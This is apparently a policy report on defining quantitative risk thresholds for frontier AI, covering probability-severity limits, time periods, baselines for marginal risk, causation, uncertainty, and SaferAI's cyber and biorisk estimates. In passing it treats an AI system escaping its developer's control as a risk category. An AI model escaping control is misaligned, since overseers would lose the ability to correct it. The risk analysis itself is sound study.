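| Loss in a year | Highest chance allowed | Certain loss of $1 billion | 1% chance of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | 10% | 100%, too high | 1%, allowed |
| $10 billion or more | 1% | 0%, allowed | 1%, allowed |
| $100 billion or more | 0.1% | 0%, allowed | 1%, too high |

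A risk threshold can set several pairs of likelihood and severity instead of one. When the harm is deaths, engineers call this an F/N curve, because it plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. The British and Swiss limits on large accidents take this form. According to Koessler and colleagues, limits with several pairs seem much more common in regulation than limits with a single pair, at least for deaths.

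The slope of the curve reflects how much worse society considers one large disaster than many small ones. In the table, the allowed chance falls tenfold each time the loss grows tenfold. A developer exactly on that line would have an expected loss of about $230 million a year from events costing $1 billion to $10 billion, and the same from events costing $10 billion to $100 billion. If the allowed chance fell a hundredfold at each step, as in the Swiss formula, the larger events would contribute only a tenth as much as the smaller ones.

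Ziosi and colleagues mention two other ways that finance summarises a range of outcomes. Value at risk is the loss that a project won't exceed, with a stated probability such as 99 percent. It's a dangerous choice for rare catastrophes because it can miss them. If a project has a 0.9 percent chance of losing $100 billion and otherwise loses nothing, its 99 percent value at risk is zero. Conditional value at risk averages the worst 1 percent of outcomes instead, which gives $90 billion.

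The EU's code of practice lets companies choose among several formats, including a band of probabilities paired with a band of damages. With wide bands, the expected loss can be unclear. A 1–5% risk of €1–10 billion in damages could mean an expected loss anywhere from €10 million to €500 million.

### Per year, per model or per flight hour

A yearly limit, such as SaferAI's example of 10 percent a year, allows a higher cumulative probability of harm over a longer period. If the years are independent, a yearly probability p becomes 1 − (1 − p)<sup>T</sup> over T years.

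| Limit as written | Chance allowed over ten years |
|---|---|
| 10% a year | 65% |
| 1% a year | 9.6% |
| 10% a decade | 10% |
| 1% over each model's life, with five new models a year | 39% |

A company that wanted a 10 percent limit for the decade would have to set a limit of about 1 percent a year. Under a limit per model (last row), a company can take more total risk by dividing one product into several models, because each release brings a new allowance. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals for safety cases (structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable) that would show that the chance of catastrophe stays below a threshold during a "deployment window". The length of the window then matters as much as the threshold. At 1 percent per window, a company with six-month windows would be allowed about twice the yearly risk of a company with twelve-month windows.

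Multiplying over years assumes that each year's risk is independent of the others, which may be wrong. Suppose the 10 percent is the probability that a model can help an amateur build a weapon, and that an attack would happen in the first year if it can and never if it can't. The chance of an attack over ten years is then 10 percent, not 65 percent. A developer should say whether its figure describes a risk that recurs each year or uncertainty about a single fact.

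Aviation sets its risk limits per flight hour. Campos and colleagues convert the American limit of one failure per billion flight hours into one failure per 114,155 plane-years (1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours), which is correct only for planes that fly continuously. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the same limit means one failure in about 333,000 years. For a world fleet of 20,000 such airliners, it means one failure about every 17 years.

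All three figures describe the same level of safety, but only the last gives the number of disasters the public would see. A limit per use also allows more harm as use grows. If an AI company promised no more than one serious harm per billion conversations and its users held a billion conversations a day, the company could cause one every day and still keep its promise.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI because it matches the business year. They also point out the drawback, which is that developing a biological weapon can take several years. Suppose a new model creates a 3 percent chance of an attack, divided as follows:

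- 0.1 percent in the first year after release;
- 0.9 percent in the second;
- 2 percent in the third.

If the limit is 1 percent and the company counts only harm within 12 months of release, the model passes because its counted risk is a tenth of the limit. If the company instead counts all harm in each calendar year, whichever model contributed to it, it breaches the limit in the third year, when the group already has what it needed from the model. For slow harms, the limit has to cover all the harm a release is likely to cause, however long it takes, when the company decides whether to release.

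Longer periods are harder to assess, as the same authors note. A company could set a yearly limit for fast harms such as cybercrime and a limit per release decision for slow ones.

### Which dangers one limit covers

American regulators once set three separate limits for a rocket launch, 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million. Koessler and colleagues describe the overall level as about the same, since 3 × 30 is 90.

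The change still affects individual launches. A launch with risks of 80 in a million from debris, 10 from toxic release and 5 from blast would have failed the old rule but would pass the new one. Operators can now choose which hazards to reduce, but people living under the flight path no longer have a separate limit on their risk from debris.

Setting a limit for AI involves the same choice, but with more dangers. If a developer applied a 1 percent limit to each of Berkeley's eight intolerable risks, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster could reach 7.7 percent. Narrower categories therefore need stricter limits. Otherwise, a company could raise the total risk it allows by dividing the same dangers into more categories.

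Under a single total, a reduction in one danger can offset an increase in another. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle, "globally at least equivalent", that lets an organisation accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Suppose a developer cuts its cyber risk from 0.8 to 0.4 percent and lets its biological risk rise from 0.1 to 0.4 percent. The sum falls from 0.9 to 0.8 percent, but the chance of an epidemic quadruples. Regulators could give epidemics more weight in the sum, or keep a ceiling for each danger as well as a cap on the total. The second option is easier to explain to the public and doesn't require anyone to decide how many hospital outages are as bad as an epidemic.

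### Whose total counts

If twelve developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year and their risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 11 percent. If each adopted the 10 percent in SaferAI's example, that chance would be about 72 percent.

The total risk depends on how the individual risks are related. Twelve risks of 1 percent add up to at most 12 percent. If they all depended on a single group of attackers who would succeed with all twelve models or with none, the total could be as low as 1 percent. A regulator that didn't know how the risks were related could add them to get an upper limit.

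It is unclear whose total risk SaferAI's example limits. It caps the chance that "an LLM" enables an attack, and "an LLM" could mean any company's model or only the developer's own. With twelve developers, the two readings differ by a factor of about twelve.

Suppose a regulator sets 1 percent a year for the whole industry. It could divide this in several ways.

- *Equal shares.* Twelve developers get about 0.08 percent each, or one in 1,200. A start-up with 10,000 users may then take as much risk as a company with 100 million, and everyone's share shrinks when a thirteenth developer arrives.
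- *Shares by use.* Larger companies get more. This follows exposure more closely for accidents, but it rewards growth, and it suits theft or loss of control badly, because a model that only its developer's staff use can still be stolen or escape.
- *Shares by benefit.* A model for medical research gets a larger share than one for advertising. Somebody then has to judge the benefits, usually from the developers' own forecasts.

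Each company would have to divide its share again. If a developer with a share of one in 1,200 splits it equally among biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, each gets one in 3,600, before any division among models. *CENTRY* divides the risk further, setting a limit for each component of an AI system. It also notes that a model's risk can change with its data, computing resources or conditions of use, so any division would need regular revision.

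When a company retires a model that runs only on its own servers, it recovers most of the share of its risk budget that the model was using. If it has published the model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the copies, so that share may be used up permanently.

### Compared with what

For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think a limit should usually apply to marginal risk, the increase that AI causes. A new danger, such as an AI system escaping control, has no pre-AI level of risk to subtract. Koessler and colleagues would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

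*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), argues that marginal risk is also easier to measure. Testers can often tell that one model helps attackers more than another even when nobody knows the overall probability of an attack. The brief lists four baselines that AI companies could use: human performance on a task, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. Human performance is a baseline for a model's ability, not a level of risk. The other three can give very different results from one another.

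Suppose the yearly chance of a major cyberattack was 1 percent before modern AI. It rose to 1.8 percent with the developer's previous model and to 2.4 percent after a rival released a stronger one. The developer's new model would raise it to 2.5 percent. The developer's limit is a rise of 0.5 percentage points.

| Baseline | Chance at the baseline | Rise with the new model | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
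| World before modern AI | 1.0% | 1.5 points | No |
| After the developer's previous model | 1.8% | 0.7 points | No |
| After the rival's model | 2.4% | 0.1 points | Yes |

Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use all of these kinds of baseline and have no common one. Two companies can therefore announce the same marginal risk but mean different things. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that shifting baselines may let total risk rise unnoticed across the industry.

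If the risk starts at 1 percent and twelve releases each add 0.4 percentage points relative to the models already available, every release stays within the 0.5-point limit, but the total risk reaches 5.8 percent. If the baseline were fixed at 1 percent, the second release would break the limit, because it would bring the increase to 0.8 points.

Risk climbs faster if the limit is relative. Twelve releases that each raise the risk by a fifth take it from 1 percent to 8.9 percent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline. For models that anyone can download, it rejects comparisons with the developer's own last release. It still sees some value in comparing a new model with other available models, because that shows how much risk a single release adds.

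European transport regulators use a moving baseline that prevents new systems from raising the risk in small steps. Their principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines for marginal risk into two kinds. A "pre-AI" baseline assumes something like the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use. It recommends that developers state which one they use and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

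SaferAI's cyber models use a pre-AI baseline. Murray and colleagues use historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate each step of an attack without language models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) then defines marginal risk as the increase when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. This is the effect of AI as a whole, so a regulator would have to decide how much of it to attribute to one company before comparing it with that company's limit.

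In the table, a fixed baseline attributes a rise of 1.5 points to the developer, although withholding the new model would prevent only 0.1 points of it. The baseline also becomes harder to estimate each year, as attackers and defenders come to depend on AI and conditions grow less like those of 2023. A regulator could use two limits, a small one on what each release adds to the risk from existing models and a larger one on the total rise since a fixed date. Once the industry reached the second limit, a release could not pass just because its own contribution was small.

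### Whether rivals' models belong in the baseline

The case for including other available models in the baseline is that a safeguard achieves little if the attacker can use another model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models that anyone can download, holds that a release adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It also cautions that a comparison on the day of release isn't enough, because users can weaken a model's protections with further training, and it recommends preset triggers for testing again.

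According to Williams and colleagues, when a company weakens its safeguards to match a rival's, total risk stays the same only if attackers know that the rival's model is dangerous, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

For accidents the argument is weaker still, because harm grows with the number of people exposed. If bad medical advice seriously harms one user in ten million a year, a rival with 100 million users causes ten cases a year, and a second company with the same safeguards and another 100 million users causes ten more. According to the brief, two models that each have a 1 percent chance of causing loss of control could double the probability compared with one such model.

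An online post, *Marginal risk is BS*, argues against the idea more broadly. It gives an example with three developers in which the total risk is 89.28 percent but the third developer adds only 2.88 points. The figures follow if each developer has an independent 80 percent chance of creating the danger and the danger, once created, has a 90 percent chance of ending in disaster. The first developer then adds 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88. If each regards itself as the last to arrive and reports only 2.88 points, the three report a combined 8.64 points, about a tenth of the total.

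One reader replied that people who build advanced AI don't justify their work this way, because they believe their participation improves the odds of a good outcome. The author answered that he was criticizing the official use of marginal risk to excuse unacceptable risks, whatever individuals believe. The arithmetic supports a narrower claim than the title. Marginal risk is the right measure of how much the risk would change if one developer withdrew, but it doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable, and the developers' separate figures don't add up to that total.

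Koessler and colleagues see another problem with counting rivals' expected models in the baseline: each company could behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered Google DeepMind's mark for risk tolerance because the company's framework lets it justify deploying a model that adds only a little risk beyond competitors' models.

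### Which harms count as caused by the model

A limit also needs a rule for deciding which harms a model caused. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal "but-for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This covers too much, since a general-purpose model contributes slightly to a vast number of events. They suggest narrowing the test, for example by counting only direct effects. Harm to users and harm by malicious actors would then count, but losses to workers displaced by AI would not.

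The but-for test can also undercount harm. Suppose an attacker could have used either of two equally capable models. Neither model was necessary for the attack, so neither developer has to count it. Meta's framework comes close to this test. In the passage Williams and colleagues quote, a model meets the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

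Deciding which AI model to hold responsible for an attack has been compared to the case of a miner who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions still hold every owner liable. An AI risk limit could likewise count every attack to which a model materially contributed. If two models contributed to the same attack, both developers would count it, and the industry's figures would add up to more than the true total. For a safety limit, counting an attack twice is better than missing it.

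### Mean, median or upper bound

Finally, a developer's estimate will be a range, so the threshold has to specify which part of the range must be below the limit. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent and a tenth puts it at 10 percent. Under a limit of 1 percent, the model easily passes on the median of 0.1 percent, narrowly fails on the mean of 1.09 percent, and exceeds the limit tenfold on the highest estimate.

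The gap between the mean and the median grows quickly with uncertainty. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and their 95th percentile is ten times the median, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. If the 95th percentile is 100 times the median, the mean is about 50 times the median.

The median doesn't reflect how worried the minority is, so it would stay at 0.1 percent even if the tenth expert said 90 percent. The mean is the correct probability for a single year if all ten experts are equally likely to be right, but one eccentric expert, or a company that chooses the panel, can determine the result. An upper bound protects the public best and gives the developer a reason to gather evidence, because a narrower range makes the threshold easier to meet. But if a danger is poorly understood, the upper bound may be so high that no model could comply.

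The EU's code handles uncertainty by requiring a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues list what the margin has to allow for, including improvements to the model after testing, tests that fail to draw out its full abilities, and safeguards that users get around. A regulator should decide where to put this caution. If it lowers the limit tenfold to be safe and also requires the upper bound of the risk estimate to fall below that limit, it has allowed for the same uncertainty twice, and developers may not know how strict the rule is.

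### What a complete threshold has to state

The examples in brackets belong to one invented limit on cyberattacks.

- The harm and its unit (direct financial losses, in 2026 dollars).
- The chance allowed at each size of harm, per event or in total (0.1 percent for a yearly total of $1 billion or more, and 0.005 percent for $10 billion or more).
- The period, and how long after a release its effects still count (each calendar year, including the effects of models released in the previous five years).
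- The territory (the whole world).
- The dangers and attackers in scope (attacks by criminals and by states, including kinds the developer has not modelled).
- The models in scope (all of the developer's models, including those that only its staff use).
- How the limit relates to a wider total (one-twelfth of the industry's allowance).
- The baseline, and whether it moves (the increase over a fixed estimate for a world with only the AI of 2023).
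- The test of causation (attacks to which a model made a material contribution, even if another model would have served).
- The safeguards that the estimate assumes (those in place at release, allowing for known ways around them).
- The part of the estimate that must be below the limit (the mean of an independent panel's estimates).

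## Whether AI risks can be estimated well enough to compare with a limit

Applying a risk limit requires an estimate to compare with it. A rough estimate is enough if its whole range falls on one side of the limit. For example, if a developer estimates yearly losses of $1 million to $50 million and the limit is $1 billion, a more precise estimate is unnecessary. If the limit falls inside the range, however, the developer can argue that the risk is either above or below it. Several groups have published trial estimates of the risk from misuse of AI, and the limit would often fall inside their ranges.

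### Building an estimate for one kind of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents the most detailed trial, a set of nine cyber risk models from SaferAI. The models follow the method of Murray and colleagues, and each covers one type of attacker, target and technique. They range from an amateur redirecting a small company's invoice payments to a state's best hacking unit stealing aircraft designs from a defence contractor. The expected yearly loss is again the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack.

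To estimate the chance of success, SaferAI divides an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups hackers' techniques under 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. The modellers keep only the objectives whose failure would ruin the attack. The attacker has to achieve all of them, so the chances multiply:

P(success) = P(s<sub>1</sub> | B) × P(s<sub>2</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>, B) × … × P(s<sub>n</sub> | s<sub>n−1</sub>, B)

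Here s<sub>i</sub> means success at step i, and B is the AI's score on a benchmark, or the baseline without AI.

SaferAI published its full working for one scenario. A gang of about ten people exploits an unpatched, internet-facing system at a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. Without AI, the best guesses give

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

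Most of these inputs are reasoned guesses. The estimate of ten gangs starts from an assumed 700 "affiliates", the groups and individuals who attack companies with ransomware supplied by larger criminal operators. SaferAI supposes that 200 of them are gangs of this size, that 80 of those attack companies of this size, that 32 of those both steal and encrypt data, and that about ten of those get in by exploiting unpatched systems. It gives a range of one to 40 gangs.

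SaferAI's figure of 200 attempts a year is a compromise between three estimates. The one based on staff time is about 150, the one based on records of successful attacks is 350, and the one based on the income a gang needs to stay motivated is 400. The last two assume that a tenth of attempts succeed, whereas the finished model uses 6.4 percent, which would raise them to about 550 and 625. SaferAI gave most weight to staff time, so 200 may still be reasonable, but the other two estimates are much higher.

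SaferAI checked part of the calculation against real data. The model implies ransom income of about $210,000 a year per gang member. Multiplied by the roughly 3,000 people SaferAI thinks are in the trade, that comes to about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that victims paid worldwide in 2024. But this only tests earnings per criminal, because the number of gangs in the scenario cancels out. The result would be the same with one gang or 40. The check also leaves out the victims' recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the estimated damage.

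### From test scores to probabilities

SaferAI then estimated how AI would change each input. It took tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench and from BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. Experts estimated, for example, the chance that the criminals would get into a network if their AI could solve a given task and all the easier ones. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), SaferAI argued that first attempts must rely heavily on expert judgement, as the US nuclear regulator has done for power plants.

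The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their answers online and gave new ones. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

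Human experts and the AI both estimated the ransomware scenario. The AI's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total losses were much higher, in some cases more than ten times as high. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth, and both could be wrong even where they agree.

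The benchmarks also only partly match the crime. Neither tests the ability to deceive or negotiate with people, so SaferAI uses Cybench, which includes cryptography puzzles, to estimate whether a victim will pay. Reducing a benchmark result to the hardest task an AI can solve also loses information. An agent running OpenAI's o3 solved five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI ranks 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. SaferAI adds up these ranks and treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It then picks the hardest of those 14 that the human experts had considered, but its paper ranks the chosen task 13th in one place and 16th, which would be too hard to qualify, in another.

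### A range from $9 million to $1.75 billion

For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI ran 100,000 simulations using the AI's estimates. The table shows the expected yearly loss when criminals have the best AI of autumn 2025 and when they have AI that can reliably solve all the benchmark tasks.

| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
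| Solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The losses in the first row range from $9 million to $1.75 billion, a difference of about 200 times. They would clearly break a limit of $5 million and probably meet a limit of $2 billion, but for a limit inside the range, the result can depend on whether the developer uses the median or the mean. If the simulated losses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their median is about $124 million and their mean about $450 million, so a developer facing a limit of $250 million would meet it only by using the median. The range would probably be wider with human estimates, because SaferAI found that its human experts were less certain than the AI.

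The most likely loss with 2025's AI isn't comparable to the $102 million without AI, though the two look almost the same, because the first is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of best guesses. Applying a limit on marginal risk would require the difference between two simulated distributions, each with a range like the one for 2025's AI.

In the models, 2025's AI raises expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and lowers them in two (ransomware against large companies and espionage by elite state units). SaferAI gives two explanations for the decreases. The AI estimators predicted that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, a flaw in the method that lowered the average by removing some of the very large losses.

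There is also some evidence against the first. In November 2025, a month after SaferAI ran its latest simulations, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). One campaign can't refute an estimate of yearly losses, and the group may not match SaferAI's elite unit. But the campaign makes it harder to believe that AI mostly got in the way of such attackers.

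The models also leave out things that a real decision would need. They assume that criminals have unrestricted use of the AI, so they don't estimate the risk that remains after a developer's safeguards. SaferAI suggests adding the probability that an attacker gets past those safeguards. The models also don't account for defenders improving their methods, and each covers a narrow category of crime. The ransomware baseline is about one five-thousandth of the $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage that Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimated.

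SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, but thinks they can already help with relative questions, such as which danger to deal with first.

### What a larger network would add

SaferAI already arranges its factors as a Bayesian network of linked probabilities. The Berkeley researchers' design would also include defences, deployment conditions and changes in attackers' behaviour, and would end with a variable for the level of risk, whose states might be "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Analysts could change one input and see how much closer the risk came to the threshold. They could also assume that the risk was intolerable and work back to the most likely causes.

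The network also gives a rule for combining opinion with data, which is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from an imaginary sample. Suppose experts think that 10 percent of employees would fall for a fraudulent email written by AI, and the analysts give this opinion the weight of 50 observations. A test then finds that 40 of 200 employees fall for one. The combined estimate is (5 + 40) / (50 + 200), or 18 percent. If the opinion had the weight of 1,000 observations, the estimate would be (100 + 40) / (1,000 + 200), or about 12 percent. (The figures are invented.)

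The inputs to such a network would therefore be a mix of measurements and assumptions. Jackson and colleagues list benchmark results, red teaming, incident data and expert opinion as sources. They acknowledge that data on AI cyber risks is often unavailable, and that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand. Where nobody has collected data, the network's estimates only reflect expert opinion.

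They suggest basing the weight on how confident the expert is, but SaferAI's study gives a reason to be careful with this. It tested whether experts whose guesses were far from the group average also gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they noticed that their colleagues disagreed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, experts scored from 0.08 to 0.8, so confidence meant quite different things for different experts. The later workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues also lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as a weakness of Bayesian networks.

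The Berkeley paper illustrates its approach with phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software, but it doesn't propose a threshold. No one yet knows whether a larger network would produce a narrower range than SaferAI's or just a more complete account of why the range is wide.

### Forecasts and a laboratory trial for biology

The best-known estimates of epidemic risk come from forecasts. In its 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, but fell to 0.4 percent if suppliers also had to screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers protected their models against misuse.

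On these figures, a limit of half a percentage point would rule out AI without the safeguards, which adds 1.2 points, and allow AI with them, which adds 0.1. But a developer can't make DNA suppliers screen their orders, so it couldn't take credit for the whole reduction. The experts were also wrong about when AI would reach that test result. They could still be right about the effects of that capability, but the date is one of the few parts of the study that anyone has been able to check.

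Laboratory trials replace some of this judgement with measurement. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 percent (about five) in the other group. A trial this small would probably miss a real doubling of the success rate, so the result doesn't rule out that AI helped.

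The researchers also pooled the results and estimated that, on a typical task, AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have done anything from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

Suppose the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.3 percent without AI and rises in proportion to success on one difficult task, and the limit allows a rise of at most 0.2 percentage points.

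| Effect of AI on the task | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Change | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.74 | 0.22% | −0.08 points | Yes |
| × 1.4 | 0.42% | +0.12 points | Yes |
| × 2.62 | 0.79% | +0.49 points | No |

The developer meets the limit at the central estimate but exceeds it at the top of the interval. If an attacker had to complete two such tasks, the central estimate would be 1.4 × 1.4, or 1.96, and the rise of 0.29 points would exceed the limit. Whether the developer meets the limit therefore also depends on how many such tasks an attacker must complete, which the trial didn't test.

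A larger trial could narrow the interval. If the true multiplier is 1.4, a trial would need about 2,000 participants, 13 times as many as this one, to bring the top of the interval down to this limit. Its results would still lag behind AI development, as the models in this trial were more than six months old when the results came out.

An earlier RAND exercise studied planning instead of laboratory skill. Teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the same teams might later have settled on a deadlier weapon or found another way to use the AI to cause mass harm. A trial can test only the route to disaster that its designers thought of.

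### Pricing disasters that have never happened

Carpenter and his co-authors think the main problem with estimating AI risk is that analysts can't give a probability to a disaster nobody has imagined, and tend to expect the future to resemble the past. Their proposed remedy comes from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Insurers had no similar past attack to go on, but the description was detailed enough for them to work out which of the buildings and workers they insured would be affected.

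For AI, teams would regularly write scenarios in this much detail, and insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each was and how much it would cost. The paper represents the total loss over a period t with a standard insurance formula:

X(t) = Z<sub>1</sub> + Z<sub>2</sub> + … + Z<sub>N(t)</sub>

N(t) is the number of disasters in the period, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the size of the losses doesn't depend on how many there are, the expected yearly loss is the average number of disasters a year times the average loss. An analyst who relies only on history would put the number of AI catastrophes at zero. If underwriters instead considered ten scenarios, each with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 and a loss of $20 billion, the expected loss would be $200 million a year. (These figures are invented too.)

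The researchers recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent of each other. They also expect detailed scenarios to correct excessive pessimism, because underwriters can give a low probability to a sequence of events that proves implausible once it is spelled out.

The Atlanta exercise is an encouraging precedent for estimating severity, but not likelihood, which is usually the harder part for AI. Insurers assumed the attack would happen and estimated what it would cost. The more detailed a scenario is, the less likely it is to happen exactly as written, so underwriters would have to price a group of similar events, and the probability would depend on how broadly they defined the group. The total risk also rises with every scenario added, so a developer could be under a limit after considering ten scenarios and over it after considering thirty.

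### Rough numbers or false authority

SaferAI argues that numbers make errors easier to spot, and its ransomware model supports this. Readers can see from the working that it assumes one success rate when estimating the number of attempts and another in the final calculation. They could not have seen this inconsistency if SaferAI had called the risk "moderate" instead.

Rough estimates are also more useful for comparing options than for checking against a limit, because some errors cancel out. If there are 40 gangs rather than the estimated ten, the estimated losses with and without a safeguard are both a quarter of the true figure, but the share of losses the safeguard removes is unchanged. The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce losses show that errors cancel out this way only if the same people estimate both sides using the same method.

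The opposing worry is that stating a guess as a probability makes it seem more reliable than it is. This worry is strongest when a company is close to its limit, because it would be tempted to quote $103 million and leave out the range. Publishing the range solves only part of the problem, since the range can be too narrow. SaferAI's AI estimators were more certain than its human experts, so a company could make a risk look better understood just by replacing people with AI.

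On present evidence, rough numbers are useful for finding errors, comparing safeguards and spotting risks far above or below a limit. They can't fairly decide a case when the limit falls inside the range of estimates, and a rule that relied on them there would mostly favor whoever chose the experts.

Better evidence on calibration could change this. Forecasters are well calibrated if their 90 percent ranges contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. Cybercrime modellers could test this within a few years by publishing ranges for the next year's ransom payments, number of active gangs and recovery costs, then counting how often the results fell inside. With 20 independent forecasts, well-calibrated modellers would have about a 1 percent chance of missing six or more. SaferAI also wants to test its AI estimators on questions with known answers, which would be more informative than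 comparing them with human guesses.

The Berkeley researchers suggest testing a network on past incidents, using only the data available beforehand. One such incident is the 2025 campaign in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. These tests are quick, but the modellers already know what happened and may build the network to fit, so forecasts made in advance would be more convincing. Controlled trials of individual attack steps, with and without AI, would also help, though SaferAI notes that they are expensive, can't realistically reproduce an elite state attack, and measure only existing AI.

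Epidemics don't happen often enough for this kind of test. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1 percent and another at 0.1 percent. If both estimates seemed equally likely at first, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic to make the lower one ten times as credible as the higher one. Forecasters could instead predict things that will be known sooner, such as when AI will pass a certain test or how novices will do in the next laboratory trial. Accurate predictions would show that they understand the individual steps towards an attack, but not that their list of steps is complete.

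## Whether a stated risk limit would constrain a company

When a company's risk estimate spans its limit, the company can choose which answer to report. GovAI and SaferAI still expect a limit to restrain companies, because executives who have published what they will tolerate find it harder to talk themselves into tolerating more. The usual reply is that they will talk themselves into a lower estimate instead. Both can happen, and companies' handling of their capability triggers gives some evidence about when. (Unless a source is named, the figures in the examples below are invented.)

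### What a company can adjust

Suppose a company has finished a model, and its staff honestly estimate a 2 percent chance each year that the model will enable a billion-dollar cyberattack.

If a company has no risk limit and estimates a risk at 2 percent, its executives consider their customers and rivals and decide the risk is acceptable. They have no reason to tamper with the estimate, because they can proceed whatever it is. Nobody can show that they would have called 2 percent too high a year earlier.

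If a company has published a risk limit of 1 percent and its estimate for a new model is higher, executives can delay the model, improve its safeguards, raise the limit or find a lower estimate. Raising the limit is embarrassing because anyone can compare the old and new limits. This puts pressure on the estimate, since staff can revisit its assumptions one at a time and give a respectable reason for each change. A company that uses capability triggers can also reword a trigger or conclude that the model hasn't reached it.

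| What the company changes | How | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | Raises 1 percent to 3 percent, or deletes it | Two documents with different numbers |
| The wording of a trigger | Replaces a figure with a word like "substantial" | Two texts, with no measure of how much more risk the new one allows |
| The finding on a trigger | Runs easier tests, or calls the result inconclusive | A conclusion that only someone with access to the model can retest |
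| The estimate | Lowers several inputs, drops a scenario or picks other experts | A number just under the limit, and the inputs only if the company publishes them |

Critics can go further and argue that a limit distorts an estimate that would otherwise have been honest, much as Holden Karnofsky argued about Anthropic's old capability triggers. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that overly rigid commitments may distort risk assessment. The public would then have a limit that doesn't constrain the company and no accurate estimate of the risk. But an accurate estimate wouldn't protect the public much either if no one had to act on it.

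### How far staff can lower an estimate unnoticed

If a misuse estimate multiplies k factors and is F times the limit, staff can bring it down to the limit by cutting every factor by

1 − F<sup>−1/k</sup>

| Factors in the estimate | Cut to each factor if the estimate is twice the limit | Cut to each factor if it is ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 54% |
| 5 | 13% | 37% |
| 10 | 7% | 21% |

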